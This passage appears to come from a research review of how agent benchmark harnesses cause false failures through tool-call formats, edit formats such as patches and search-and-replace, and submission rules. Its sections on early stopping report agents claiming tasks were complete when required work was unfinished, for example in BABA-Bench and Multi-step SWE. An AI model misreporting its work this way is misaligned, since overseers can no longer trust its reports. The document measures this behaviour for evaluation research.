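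On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 41.2 points in the published results but trailed it by 27.0 on the shared harness. After inspecting the runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short calls that the harness could execute directly, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the format. But a general problem with the format of GPT-4o's calls should have hurt it on the airline tasks too, where both models improved on their published scores and GPT-4o stayed ahead, 44.0% to 38.0%. The published scores also come from earlier runs, and the hosted models may have changed since then.

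DeepSeek-V3.2's scores fell in all three parts of τ²-bench, by 11.1 to 35.5 points. The shared harness limits each agent to 20 steps, which may have contributed. Across all the benchmarks, 24.5% of the failure labels that Zhu and colleagues' classifier gave this model were for running out of steps.

### A reply that ends one run and continues another

Zhu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on one question from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. The task was to name the headmistress of a school that a football coach had attended. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same search tools and the same live web in BFCL's own harness and in the shared harness. In BFCL's harness, it made three searches and then answered "I do not know", with 17 steps left. In the shared harness, it found the right name in five steps, or in eight when the search results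 came without text excerpts.

BFCL accepts a reply without a tool call as the final answer. The shared harness treats it as an invalid step and lets the run continue, because the model must call a special tool to finish. Here the stricter rule may help the model, because giving up in prose doesn't end the run, but in other cases it can hurt, because a correct answer in prose doesn't count as finishing either.

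The comparison covers only one question and can't show that this rule caused the difference. BFCL's prompt also tells the model to reply "I do not know" when it lacks an answer, and the two harnesses store past steps and report errors differently. Zhu and colleagues list the rule and these three other differences as possible causes, and they describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

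### Format errors among newer models

Structured calls haven't eliminated format errors. Zhu and colleagues had a language model label the failed runs of four newer models on the shared harness, using categories drawn partly from AgentBench and other benchmarks. Parsing failures, in which the harness could not read the output, made up 37.8% of the labels for DeepSeek-V3.2, more than any other category, and 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Tool invocation errors, in which the model called a tool that doesn't exist or passed invalid arguments, made up 12.9% for GPT-5-mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B.

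A run can have several labels, so these are not percentages of failed runs, let alone of false failures. A model may send one malformed call, recover, and then fail because of faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning was the most common label for three of the four models, reaching 71.6% for Qwen3-235B.

Format errors can also make a safety score too high when a benchmark counts a harmful call it can't parse as safe behaviour. Agent-SafetyBench measures how often an agent behaves safely when a task could lead it to do harm. On the shared harness, Llama 3.1 70B's safety score dropped by about 10 points, to 21.0%, and Qwen2.5 72B's dropped by about 14 points, to 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more of the models' actions now ran, including unsafe ones that a parsing failure would have blocked. As with the database tasks, they inspected runs but didn't isolate the cause.

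### Correct actions that the harness changes

Some harnesses accept a correct action and then carry out a different one, which, unlike a rejection, leaves no error message in the log. Aggarwal and colleagues found several such faults with a test program called CUA-AutoDebug. It runs a small desktop application that records every key press and mouse event it receives. The model gets a simple instruction, such as to click a coloured square, and the test compares what the model requested, what the harness executed and what the application received. This shows whether the model requested the wrong action or the harness failed to execute the right one as requested.

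In the Gemini harness, a command to scroll down by five mouse-wheel clicks scrolled up by 600, because the harness reversed the direction and treated a distance in pixels as a number of clicks. When the model sent a command to press F5 or Page Down, the harness typed the key's name as text. The Qwen3.5 harness ignored middle clicks, and it released the Ctrl key before a Ctrl-click, which turned the action into an ordinary click. When the model sent a mouse movement followed by a scroll or drag, the harness executed only the movement and silently discarded the later call.

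These faults are harder for a model to recover from than a format error because the model receives only the next screenshot, in which the page has moved the wrong way or nothing has happened. It may repeat the action, which fails again, or infer that the application works differently than expected. A person reading the log sees a sensible request followed by an odd result and could easily mistake the failure for poor planning.

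Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the layer below the harness, which delivers input to the desktop, by sending it predefined actions with no model involved. Of the 94 supported test cases, 11 failed with PyAutoGUI, a common tool for controlling a mouse and keyboard from a program. A request to type `<` produced `>`, accented letters disappeared, and the name of a shell variable turned into a file path. After repairs, all 94 passed in each of five repetitions.

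In one test, a model described a triple-click but requested a double-click, which Aggarwal and colleagues counted as the model's error rather than the software's. The audit shows that correct actions went wrong, but not how many benchmark tasks failed as a result. A reversed scroll would matter much more on a task that requires reading a long document than on one that fits on a single screen. Measuring the effect would require running the same tasks with and without the faults, and Aggarwal and colleagues report no such comparison.

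## How edit formats clash with what a model was trained on

A harness can accept a tool call and still reject the file change inside it, because the change has its own syntax, called the edit format. Some formats require the model to copy the old code exactly before writing the new code. Developers train their models on particular formats, so a benchmark that gives every model the same edit tool gives some of them an unfamiliar one.

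mini-SWE-agent avoids the problem by having no edit tool. Of the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares, it is the only one in which the model changes files directly with shell commands.

### One change in four formats

In the time-zone example, suppose the fix has to change the last line of this function in `zones.py`:

    def get_zone(name):
        key = name.strip()
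        return ZONES[key]

The new line is `return ZONES[ALIASES.get(key, key)]`. In the simplest format, the model resends the whole file with that line replaced. No parser will reject it, because any text is a valid file. But if `zones.py` has 400 lines, the model has to reproduce the other 399, and any line it drops or alters becomes part of the edit. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes this format as robust for complex restructuring but costly and error-prone for long files.

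A patch contains only the changed lines and a few lines around them. This one uses V4A, OpenAI's patch format:

    *** Begin Patch
    *** Update File: zones.py
    @@ def get_zone(name):
         key = name.strip()
    -    return ZONES[key]
    +    return ZONES[ALIASES.get(key, key)]
    *** End Patch

The model must write both outer markers and start each line of code with a minus sign, a plus sign or a space. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* includes a parser for the format, which raises an error if the end marker is missing, if a line of code starts with any other character, or if the old lines don't occur together in the file. When the parser finds no exact match for the old lines, it tries again ignoring trailing spaces and then ignoring indentation. The more common unified diff, which git produces, also has line numbers and line counts at the top of each block, so the model has to state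 a block's length before writing it.

A rejected patch can also look like a success. In the SWE-bench prompt that OpenAI published for GPT-4.1, the tool prints "Done!" whether or not the patch applied, and the model has to look for warnings above that word. If it misses them, it tests unchanged code.

Search-and-replace takes the old text and the new text as separate arguments:

    {"file_path": "zones.py",
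     "old_string": "    return ZONES[key]",
     "new_string": "    return ZONES[ALIASES.get(key, key)]"}

The old text has to match the file exactly, and most tools require it to occur only once. If a second function also ends with `return ZONES[key]`, the harness rejects this edit. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) separated this problem from models' mistakes by deriving 97 edits mechanically from known solutions. Search-and-replace failed on 11 of them, always because the search text occurred in several places.

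The programmer antirez explains that edit tools require the exact old text because an instruction such as "change line 22" would overwrite the wrong code if the user were editing the same file or the model had imagined what the line contains. But retyping the old text uses tokens, and the model may get spaces or special characters wrong.

The fourth format tries to keep the check without the retyping. When the model reads a file, each line arrives with its number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's content:

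    14:7c|def get_zone(name):
    15:e2|    key = name.strip()
    16:b9|    return ZONES[key]

The model then outputs an edit that replaces line `16:b9` with a new line. If the line has changed since the model read it, the hash should no longer match, so the harness rejects the edit.

| Format | What the model must copy exactly | Slip that causes rejection | Slip that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
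| Whole file | Every unchanged line | None | A line lost elsewhere in the file |
| Patch (V4A) | Markers, line prefixes, old lines | A missing end marker, or old lines that aren't in the file | Wrong indentation in the new line |
| Search-and-replace | The old text | One wrong character, or text that occurs twice | Wrong indentation in the new line |
| Line tags | The tag | A mistyped or outdated tag | The valid tag of a neighbouring line |

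The slips that cause rejection all concern old code or markers, so a harness can reject an edit whose new line is perfect.

### Measuring the format on its own

In 2023, the open-source coding assistant Aider compared edit formats on its own benchmark and reported that switching from search-and-replace to unified diffs raised scores and reduced unhelpful output. According to a later summary by the programmer Can Bölük, a GPT-4 model's score rose from 26% to 59%, while GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with unified diffs because it couldn't reliably write a valid one. Aider's headline described the model as less "lazy" with the new format, so the format seems to have changed what the model wrote as well as whether the parser accepted it. Aider now has 13 formats and chooses between them by model.

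SWE-bench originally asked models to write a patch, which could fail because it was malformed, because it didn't match the file, or because it applied but didn't fix the bug. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tests the formatting step separately. It uses 1,000 real code changes in five languages and gives the model both the old and the new version of each file. The model only has to express the difference in a given format, and a program applies its answer to the old file. A failure can't come from not knowing the fix, because the fixed code is in the prompt.

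The table shows the percentage of edited files that exactly matched the new version, ignoring blank lines. The last column gives results for a unified diff that uses the words ADD, DEL and CON in place of plus signs, minus signs and spaces.

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace | Diff with word markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 95 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82 | 94 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 88 | 36 |
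| GPT-4o | 41 | 73 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 23 | 68 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 7 | 0 |

Search-and-replace was the best format for every model in the table except GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest, which did far better with a unified diff. A harness designer who tested only the larger models would have chosen search-and-replace, which made GPT-4.1 nano fail almost every time.

The word markers carry the same information as the usual symbols, and the prompt described each format and gave an example. GPT-4.1 still fell from 81% to 8%. Unfamiliarity is a plausible cause, because public code contains huge numbers of ordinary diffs and presumably almost none with these markers. Glukhov and colleagues suggest instead that the longer markers make the format more complex, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

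GPT-4.1's results are clearer evidence of a habit learned in training. When the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, only 36% of its answers could be applied. In more than half of all cases, it wrote V4A, the format OpenAI trained it on. Describing the unified diff format raised the share that could be applied to 79%. But when the task was to apply a diff and return the finished code, the same description lowered GPT-4.1's exact matches from 92% to 81%, because it returned a diff in more than 10% of cases. It had solved those cases correctly without the description.

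When the format was described to GPT-4o, 97% of its unified diffs had valid syntax but only 58% could be applied, so most failures came from old lines that didn't match the file rather than from invalid syntax. The scoring ignored line numbers where it could, so a stricter tool would have rejected more diffs.

These figures come from single answers by models released in 2024 and 2025 that didn't reason at length first. An agent usually gets an error message and another attempt, so the effect on its final score should be smaller.

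### Bölük's test of three edit tools

The largest reported effect of an edit format comes from a test with agents. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, February 2026) compared three edit tools in oh-my-pi, Bölük's own version of the open-source coding agent Pi. One tool took OpenAI-style patches, one took search-and-replace edits, and the third used line tags, which he calls hashline.

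Each task began with a random file from React, a JavaScript library. A program introduced a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return, and described it plainly, naming the file and often the function. The agent started in a fresh session with tools to read, edit and write files. Bölük tested 16 models on 180 tasks with each edit tool and ran every task three times.

Patches gave the worst results for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2% of the time. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% after the format changed. The line tags matched or beat search-and-replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer kept retrying failed edits.

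The result for Grok Code Fast 1 fits the definition of a false failure well. The model and the tasks stayed the same, and the model could evidently do at least two-thirds of the tasks, so the edit tool caused about 62 percentage points of its failures with patches. But small bugs with precise descriptions make that gap as large as possible, because writing the edit is most of the work when the bug is easy to find. On SWE-bench, a model with a perfect edit tool would still fail many tasks.

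Bölük also designed the winning format and the harness, and he may have spent more effort on the tool description and error messages for his own format than for the other two. His grader compared the edited file with the original, so a valid fix that looked different counted as a failure. This grading lowers the scores for all three tools but probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference between them. It could affect smaller gains, such as the 5.0 points he reports for Gemini 3 Flash.

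### A partial replication

In *Hashline vs Replace*, the programmer nwyin repeated the comparison of search-and-replace with line tags in a different harness, leaving out patches. The test used the same kind of planted bug, but in Python, TypeScript and Rust, with 20 tasks per language. Three models attempted each task once.

The advantage of line tags disappeared. Across the three models combined, search-and-replace solved 143 of 180 tasks and line tags solved 136. Line tags did worse only in Python, where they solved 41 tasks and search-and-replace solved 50. The two formats tied at 48 in TypeScript, and line tags led 47 to 45 in Rust. nwyin suggests that Python's reliance on indentation makes line-based edits riskier. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 mini, solved 35 tasks with line tags and 37 without them.

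The samples are small, and the line-tag results came from earlier runs. Still, both tests are consistent with a weaker claim, that which of these two formats is better depends on the model and the code. nwyin concludes that the edit format isn't the bottleneck for current models. That may be true of the choice between search-and-replace and line tags, but we can infer little from it about patches, which caused the largest losses in Bölük's test.

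In the replication, 114 search-and-replace edits succeeded and 20 failed. In about 11 of the failures, the model invented the text to be replaced, so it matched nothing in the file. In about eight, the model included line numbers in that text. Only one failed because of trailing whitespace. Some harnesses try to accept near matches, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a chain of nine increasingly loose matching methods. nwyin's simpler version, which ignores surrounding whitespace and normalises characters, did not take effect in any of the 134 edits.

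nwyin blames the model for the line numbers. But many harnesses show files with numbered lines, and a model that copies what it sees will copy the numbers too. The starter prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tells the model that such prefixes are not part of the code, so OpenAI evidently expects the same mistake and tries to prevent it in the harness.

### What developers say about trained edit tools

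*Using GPT-4.1* says that OpenAI trained the model extensively on V4A, the company's preferred edit format. The *Codex Prompting Guide* strongly recommends using OpenAI's exact `apply_patch` tool because the Codex model was also trained on its format. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, developers who use the built-in version don't supply a schema, because the model can already build the call without one.

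GPT-4.1 was trained on this format but still doesn't always write a valid call, as OpenAI reports in a change to its Codex harness titled *fix: provide tolerance for apply_patch tool*. The mistake was predictable, so the developers added a lenient mode that recovers from it. A benchmark that copied the tool's description but wrote its own strict parser would fail some calls that OpenAI's harness accepts.

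The most direct comparison between developers comes from Cursor, whose code editor runs models from several companies. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz write that OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to use string replacement. Models from either company can use the other's format, but they use extra reasoning tokens and make more mistakes when they do. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. Heule and Katz don't say how large the effect is.

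Tool names can matter as well. Cursor (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models* that OpenAI's Codex models learn to do most of their work through the shell. When such a model struggled with a difficult edit in Cursor, it sometimes wrote the file with a short Python script instead of using the edit tool. Cursor then made its tool names and definitions more like their shell equivalents, such as `rg` for searching. On a benchmark that gives the model access to a shell, the Python script could save a run that would otherwise fail because of a strict edit tool.

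A model can be so used to certain tools that it calls them even when they aren't available. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed a harness's tools for reading, searching and editing files and left the model with bash. Nemotron-3 30B kept calling the removed tools. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15.

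Its score fell from 12 solved tasks to 3. About 59 runs ended this way, but the net loss was only nine tasks because the model would have failed most of those tasks even with its usual tools. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same change reduced its score from 126 solved tasks to 51. The largest model in the same family, Nemotron-3 550B, did better with bash alone, rising from 65.8% to 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified at less than half the cost. Fan and colleagues point out that the removed tools also checked edits for errors, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences.

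### Fields that newer Claude models invent

Familiarity with one tool can also make a strong model worse at using a similar one. In July 2026 Ronacher, in *Better Models: Worse Tools*, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add fields that don't exist to Pi's edit tool. He saw this in none of the older Claude models. Pi accepts several replacements in one call, as a list called `edits`. Applied to the time-zone fix, a faulty call would look like this:

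    {"path": "zones.py",
     "edits": [
       {"oldText": "    return ZONES[key]",
        "newText": "    return ZONES[ALIASES.get(key, key)]",
        "requireUnique": true}]}

Pi's schema has no field called `requireUnique`, so Pi rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. Other invented field names included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `oldText2`. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were byte-for-byte correct. mini-SWE-agent ignores undeclared arguments, so it would have accepted a call with an extra field like these.

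The fault depended heavily on the session's history. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. It appeared in longer sessions, after the model had read files, found a problem and written an edit of several lines. When Ronacher continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. That session was already known to cause trouble, so the 20% isn't an estimate for typical use. Removing the model's earlier thinking blocks (its written reasoning) from the history halved the failure rate. Strict tool calling, which prevents the model from generating a field outside the schema, ended the failures.

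Ronacher suspects the cause is that Anthropic now trains its models inside Claude Code, its own coding harness, or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes a flat set of arguments: `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all`. Ronacher found in the program's compressed code that the tool also accepts alternative names such as `old_str` and `path`, repairs broken character codes and silently drops unknown fields. If the training harness tolerates the same mistakes, a slightly wrong call still completes the task and earns a reward, so training does little to correct the mistake.

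This theory would explain why the extra field appears after the new text, where Claude Code's tool allows an optional field. Pi's version has no such option, so the model has no trained name for the field and may generate a different one each time. The theory also fits the fact that only newer models are affected, and that the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested didn't have the problem.

But nobody outside Anthropic can check how the company trained these models, and the theory doesn't obviously explain why removing old thinking blocks helped. The nested list may also be harder to write, because the model apparently has to put several lines of code inside JSON, with every quotation mark and line break escaped. That alone can't explain why older models managed it, but it could combine with a trained habit. A good test would be to run the same session with a flat edit tool that uses Claude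 Code's argument names. If the invented fields disappeared, the shape of the tool would be to blame, but if they remained, that would be evidence against the theory.

pi-mono's *Changelog* records that Pi made the nested list its only accepted form because models had produced invalid calls when they could choose between single and multiple edits. The list-only schema reduced those errors but may have led newer Claude models to make a different kind of invalid call.

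Ronacher counted rejected calls, not failed tasks, and many of the rejections probably only used extra tokens. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) measured both cost and accuracy for a different model and change of tool. When GPT-5 mini had to use string replacement instead of an editing tool that worked with the structure of code, its costs rose by 38.7% but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Heule and Katz warn that each error also stays in the conversation and can make the model's later decisions worse.

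### Whether models can learn to switch formats

Simon Willison (2026) responded to Ronacher's findings by asking whether independent harnesses like Pi should carry several edit tools and pick the best one for each model. Cursor, Aider and the open-source harness OpenCode already do so. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool in place of the string replacement tool it gives other models.

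The alternative is to train models on more formats. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that many models learn a single template for tool calls and become less reliable when a harness uses another. The Qwen team trained on many templates instead and found that this made the model better at formatting calls correctly in new templates.

*DCAS* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared models in four harnesses, including OpenHands, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and every model with extra training on agent tasks did worse in at least one harness that it hadn't been trained in. One of these models had learned from runs in many formats, but its performance still depended on the harness. The two results may be compatible, because the Qwen team measured whether calls had the right form, while *DCAS* measured whether models completed tasks, which also depends on other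 habits that a model picks up from its training harness. Some of the failures in *DCAS* were unrelated to format. For example, two models initially failed every request in Claude Code because it specified a longer context than they could handle.

Larger models may depend less on a harness's tool conventions. *FrogNano* (2026) built a harness with five tools named after Claude Code's because a model with 4 billion parameters handled those conventions more reliably. The much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% in both the old harness and the new one.

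*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that edit tools make little difference. It ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Only Pi and OpenCode have tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored almost the same in all three harnesses. Only one of the six comparisons between harnesses for these two models showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. Across all the runs, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the task itself 32%.

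These results suggest that strong models can work equally well with bash or search-and-replace. They don't contradict Bölük's finding about patches, because none of the three harnesses normally requires non-OpenAI models to write patches.

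## How runs are lost when the model must stop and submit

After the model makes its edits, the harness has to detect that the work is finished and pass it to the grader. Most harnesses rely on a submit tool, a printed marker, a file at an agreed path, or a reply without a tool call. A required file determines what the grader receives but doesn't end the run by itself. Any of these rules can keep finished work from reaching the grader or cause unfinished work to be treated as final.

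| Rule | Finished work never arrives | Unfinished work counts as final |
|---|---|---|
| Submit tool | The model announces its answer in prose and never calls the tool | Reminders to submit prompt the model to hand in a draft |
| Printed marker | The model writes the command as text, so it never runs | The model prints the marker before testing its fix |
| File at an agreed path | The model saves the file under another name or in another folder | An early draft is at that path when time runs out |
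| Reply without a tool call | The run reaches its limit before the final reply | The model sends a progress note on its own |

### Submit tools and progress notes

The evaluation framework Inspect supports two of these rules in its standard agent. According to *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the default agent runs until the model calls a tool named `submit()`. If a reply contains no tool call, the harness sends a message telling the model to continue, or to call `submit()` if it has finished. If a developer turns off the submit tool, the run ends at the first reply without a tool call.

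UK AISI recommends an explicit submit tool partly because models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then don't. Suppose the model in the time-zone example has edited `zones.py` and created `aliases.py`, then writes "Next I'll add the new file to `setup.cfg`" but makes no call. If the run uses a submit tool, the model gets a reminder and can make the last edit; otherwise the run ends there, and the grader receives a library that crashes on import.

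The reminder can also lead a model to submit work it would otherwise have improved. It follows every reply without a tool call and names only `submit()`, so a model that asks a question gets the same message as one that has finished. UK AISI gives no figures on how often this leads to early submission. By default, Inspect treats the first submission as final. It can allow more attempts, but the model then receives feedback that its earlier answer was wrong, which makes the task easier.

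Harnesses built for everyday use often end a run at the first reply without a tool call, a rule Anthropic describes in the documentation for its agent software development kit. In one example, Claude spends three turns reading files, fixing a bug and running the tests, then reports success in a fourth turn that contains only text. Anthropic warns developers who cap the number of turns to allow for that last one. With a cap of three, Claude would fix the bug and pass the tests, but the run would end with an error and no final response. A grader that tests the project's files could still give full credit, but one that reads the final response would have nothing to score.

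GitHub's Copilot software kit also lets the model decide when to stop, but it has separate signals for an idle session and a completed task. The idle signal always fires when the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. A benchmark that waits for this signal and then grades the result will treat an interrupted job like a finished one.

The harness's own prompt can cause the model to send the progress note that ends a run. OpenAI (2025) tells developers who use GPT-5-Codex to remove any request for preambles, which are short messages about what the model is going to do, because such requests make it stop before the task is complete. The *Codex Prompting Guide* extends the warning to upfront plans and status updates, and OpenAI repeats it in a guide for a later Codex model. None of these sources gives a failure rate. The runs probably end early because a harness that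 stops at the first reply without a tool call will stop at a status update sent on its own.

Inspect's default prompt asks the model to describe its planned tool calls before making them, which is close to what OpenAI advises against. The submit tool makes this request fairly safe, because a description without a call only triggers a reminder. In a harness without that protection, the same wording could cause Codex models to fail runs that other models would complete.

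Some runs contain no tool call. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, counted such failures for eight model configurations on 206 tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each had 71, while GPT-5.4 had 13. *EmailBench* cautions that a reply without a call may be a refusal, but it may also be a question or a plan. Only the text of the reply can show which.

### A completion command that never ran

In mini-SWE-agent, a reply without a call causes the opposite problem, because the harness rejects it and keeps going. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, asked models to build working agents for businesses, such as one that handles airline bookings. In their harness, a main agent passes the coding to a second agent that runs in mini-SWE-agent. During one run, the second agent, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote this as ordinary text:

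    echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT && cat /work/out/report.txt

The command was fine, but it never ran because the model hadn't put it in a bash call. The run went on to produce 80 format errors and reached the main agent's limit of 40 turns without delivering anything. A harness that ends the run at the first reply without a call would have treated the same reply as a normal ending.

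Srivastava and colleagues note that this excerpt may not be typical of all 80 errors. The excerpt also doesn't show whether the code was any good, so the run is a protocol failure only if the model had a usable agent ready to submit. Of the 287 builds they classified, 28 ended without a submission, 26 of them at the 40-turn limit. GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 17 of the 28, Claude Haiku 4.5 for six and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for five. The four stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, submitted something every time.

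### Models that stop too soon

A model can also follow the submission rule but submit too early. *PaperBench* (2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine learning papers and used a language model to grade the results against detailed rubrics. Its basic agent let the model end the run at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early and reported either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

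*PaperBench* then tried a second agent that removed the option to finish early and prompted the model to work in small steps. The table shows the average scores in percent.

| Model | Could finish early | Had to use the full time |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

o1's score nearly doubled, so the basic agent clearly understated what it could do. But the second agent also had different prompts, and the fall in Claude's score suggests that those mattered too. *PaperBench* suspects that they suited OpenAI's models better. It also suspects that Claude would have beaten o1 if the basic agent had only lost its option to stop, but it reports no such run. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of the gaps say little about current ones.

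Most of o1's gain came from writing more code. Its score rose from 19.5% to 43.3% on rubric items about whether the code implements the right method. It fell from 5.7% to 4.5% on items that require the code to run successfully, and stayed at zero on items that compare the results with the paper's. A submission gets no credit on the last two kinds of items unless it includes a script named `reproduce.sh`, even if it has a working script with another name. The low scores could therefore come from either a misnamed script or code that didn't work.

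*Back to Basics* (2026) isolated the effect of early stopping more cleanly, in an agent that operates websites. Training on short exercises had taught the agent to end long tasks early, and its median run on the WebArena-Lite benchmark shrank from 40 steps to eight. The researchers then trained it on the same exercises without the final "done" step. It now used all 40 allowed actions in 96% of runs, but its success rate barely changed, from 20.3% to 22.5%. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 39.2% to 34.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. The extra steps didn't help because the agent couldn't combine the short exercises into a whole task.

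Current models still misjudge when they are done. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents work through long cases on behalf of patients, with up to 150 actions per run. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish tool while required work was unfinished, and 219 reached the action limit. Nearly all the agents that finished early had done some work first. A higher limit could help some models, such as Inkling, which used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. It would not help Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose 87 incomplete runs all ended before the limit.

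A model's own report is a poor guide to whether the work is complete. Of the 717 final summaries in *BABA-Bench* that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that missed at least one required outcome. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that in long programming tasks, agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without naming any failing check or missing requirement. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

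Few of these runs are likely to be false failures. The agents had time left and knew how to submit, so a different submission format wouldn't have completed their work. A harness that checks the work before accepting a submission might make some of them pass, but only by getting the model to do more work.

### Valid completion in 52,168 runs

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how runs end, on a much larger scale. They combined four harnesses (Codex CLI, OpenCode, Pi CLI and LangChain's DeepAgents) with four core models on six benchmarks, and ran every task four times. They left DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview out of two benchmarks because it can't process images. The study covers 52,168 runs, including those from two further systems that pair a model with a fixed harness and from an extra test condition.

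Their main measure of how runs end is the valid completion rate, which is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. For each run, let N be 1 if it ends normally and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if it leaves something the grader can read and 0 otherwise. The rate is the average of N × V over all tasks and repetitions.

Each benchmark's grader reads a different kind of output. SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, requires a patch that applies to the project. AgentSkillOS, where agents produce documents and other files, requires a new file at a path specified in the task. ClawMark simulates several days of office work, and its grader checks the state of the office's services. That state is always available to check, so the rate on ClawMark depends only on whether the run ended normally.

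Zhang and colleagues split the remaining runs into those that broke off before a normal ending, for example through a crash or a timeout, and those that ended normally but produced nothing gradable. DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs in the first way as in the second, while Codex CLI's losses were about evenly divided. Losses on Terminal-Bench 2 and ClawMark were mostly runs that broke off, while SWE-bench-45 and AgentSkillOS also had many runs that ended normally with nothing to grade. On VitaBench, where agents handle customers' requests through a fixed set of tools, at least 98% of runs were valid in every combination. Scores there still ranged from 22.9% to 51.0%, so differences in how runs ended can't explain that spread.

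Not all of these losses are false failures. Many of the broken-off runs ran out of time. On LOCA-Bench, which tests long tasks with a large amount of context, Kimi K2.7 had 251 runtime errors in 300 runs with DeepAgents, and 235 of them looked like timeouts. Other broken-off runs succeeded. On SWE-bench-45, 25 runs ended abnormally but still fixed the bug and got credit for it.

Runs lost at submission are ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues treat stopping without a patch as a normal ending, so these runs can include ones where the model stopped before writing any code. A correct patch that the harness failed to collect would be counted the same way.

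Whether a run ends with a valid patch can depend heavily on the pairing of model and harness. On SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI got a valid patch from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 177 of 180 runs but from Kimi K2.7 in only 71. With OpenCode, Kimi produced a valid patch in 171 runs and scored 48.9%, compared with 10.6% in Codex CLI. Kimi and Codex CLI often failed together, even though Kimi can evidently produce patches and Codex CLI can collect them.

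### MiniMax M3 and the missing files

The most striking gap between valid runs and all runs comes from MiniMax M3 with Codex CLI on AgentSkillOS. Its overall score was 36.4 out of 100. Only 44 of its 120 runs were valid, and those averaged about 95, which is 58.4 points above the overall score, so the other 76 must have averaged less than 3.

The 44 valid runs are not a random sample, so they don't show that the model would have scored about 95 if all its files had arrived. The benchmark has 30 tasks, each attempted four times, so 44 runs could come from as few as 11 tasks. If the model tended to deliver files on the easy tasks and get stuck on the hard ones, the valid runs would score well even if no finished work was lost in the other runs.

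At least some of the runs were lost at the handoff. Across all three models tested with Codex CLI on this benchmark, only 39 of 360 runs ended abnormally. Even if all 39 were MiniMax's, at least 37 of its 76 invalid runs ended normally but left no new file at an expected path. These runs could be false failures if the model saved a good file in the wrong folder, but it may also have produced no file at all.

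The same model scored 93.5 in OpenCode, with 97% of runs valid. This is better evidence that MiniMax could do most of the tasks, because it covers nearly all of them rather than a favourable subset. It doesn't show that the file rule caused the failures, though, since the two harnesses differ in other ways too. MiniMax averaged 38 million tokens per run in Codex CLI and 3.7 million in OpenCode. A few runaway sessions could account for much of the Codex CLI average, but it suggests that at least some runs went wrong well before the handoff. Counting the false failures would require searching the containers for finished files in other places and grading them.

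### Kimi K2.7's valid runs with low scores

Kimi K2.7 shows the reverse pattern on ClawMark. Almost all its runs in Codex CLI and Pi CLI ended normally but scored very low. The table gives the results for 400 runs per harness. The column for unrealised actions shows the share of runs with at least one reply that included a stated intention to act in the model's reasoning, but no tool call or visible text.

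| Harness | Score (0–100) | Valid runs (%) | Runs with an unrealised action (%) | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88.00 | 0 | 3.217 |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53.25 | 0 | 9.745 |
| Codex CLI | 11.96 | 100.00 | 6.75 | 0.173 |
| Pi CLI | 11.93 | 99.25 | 40.50 | 0.056 |

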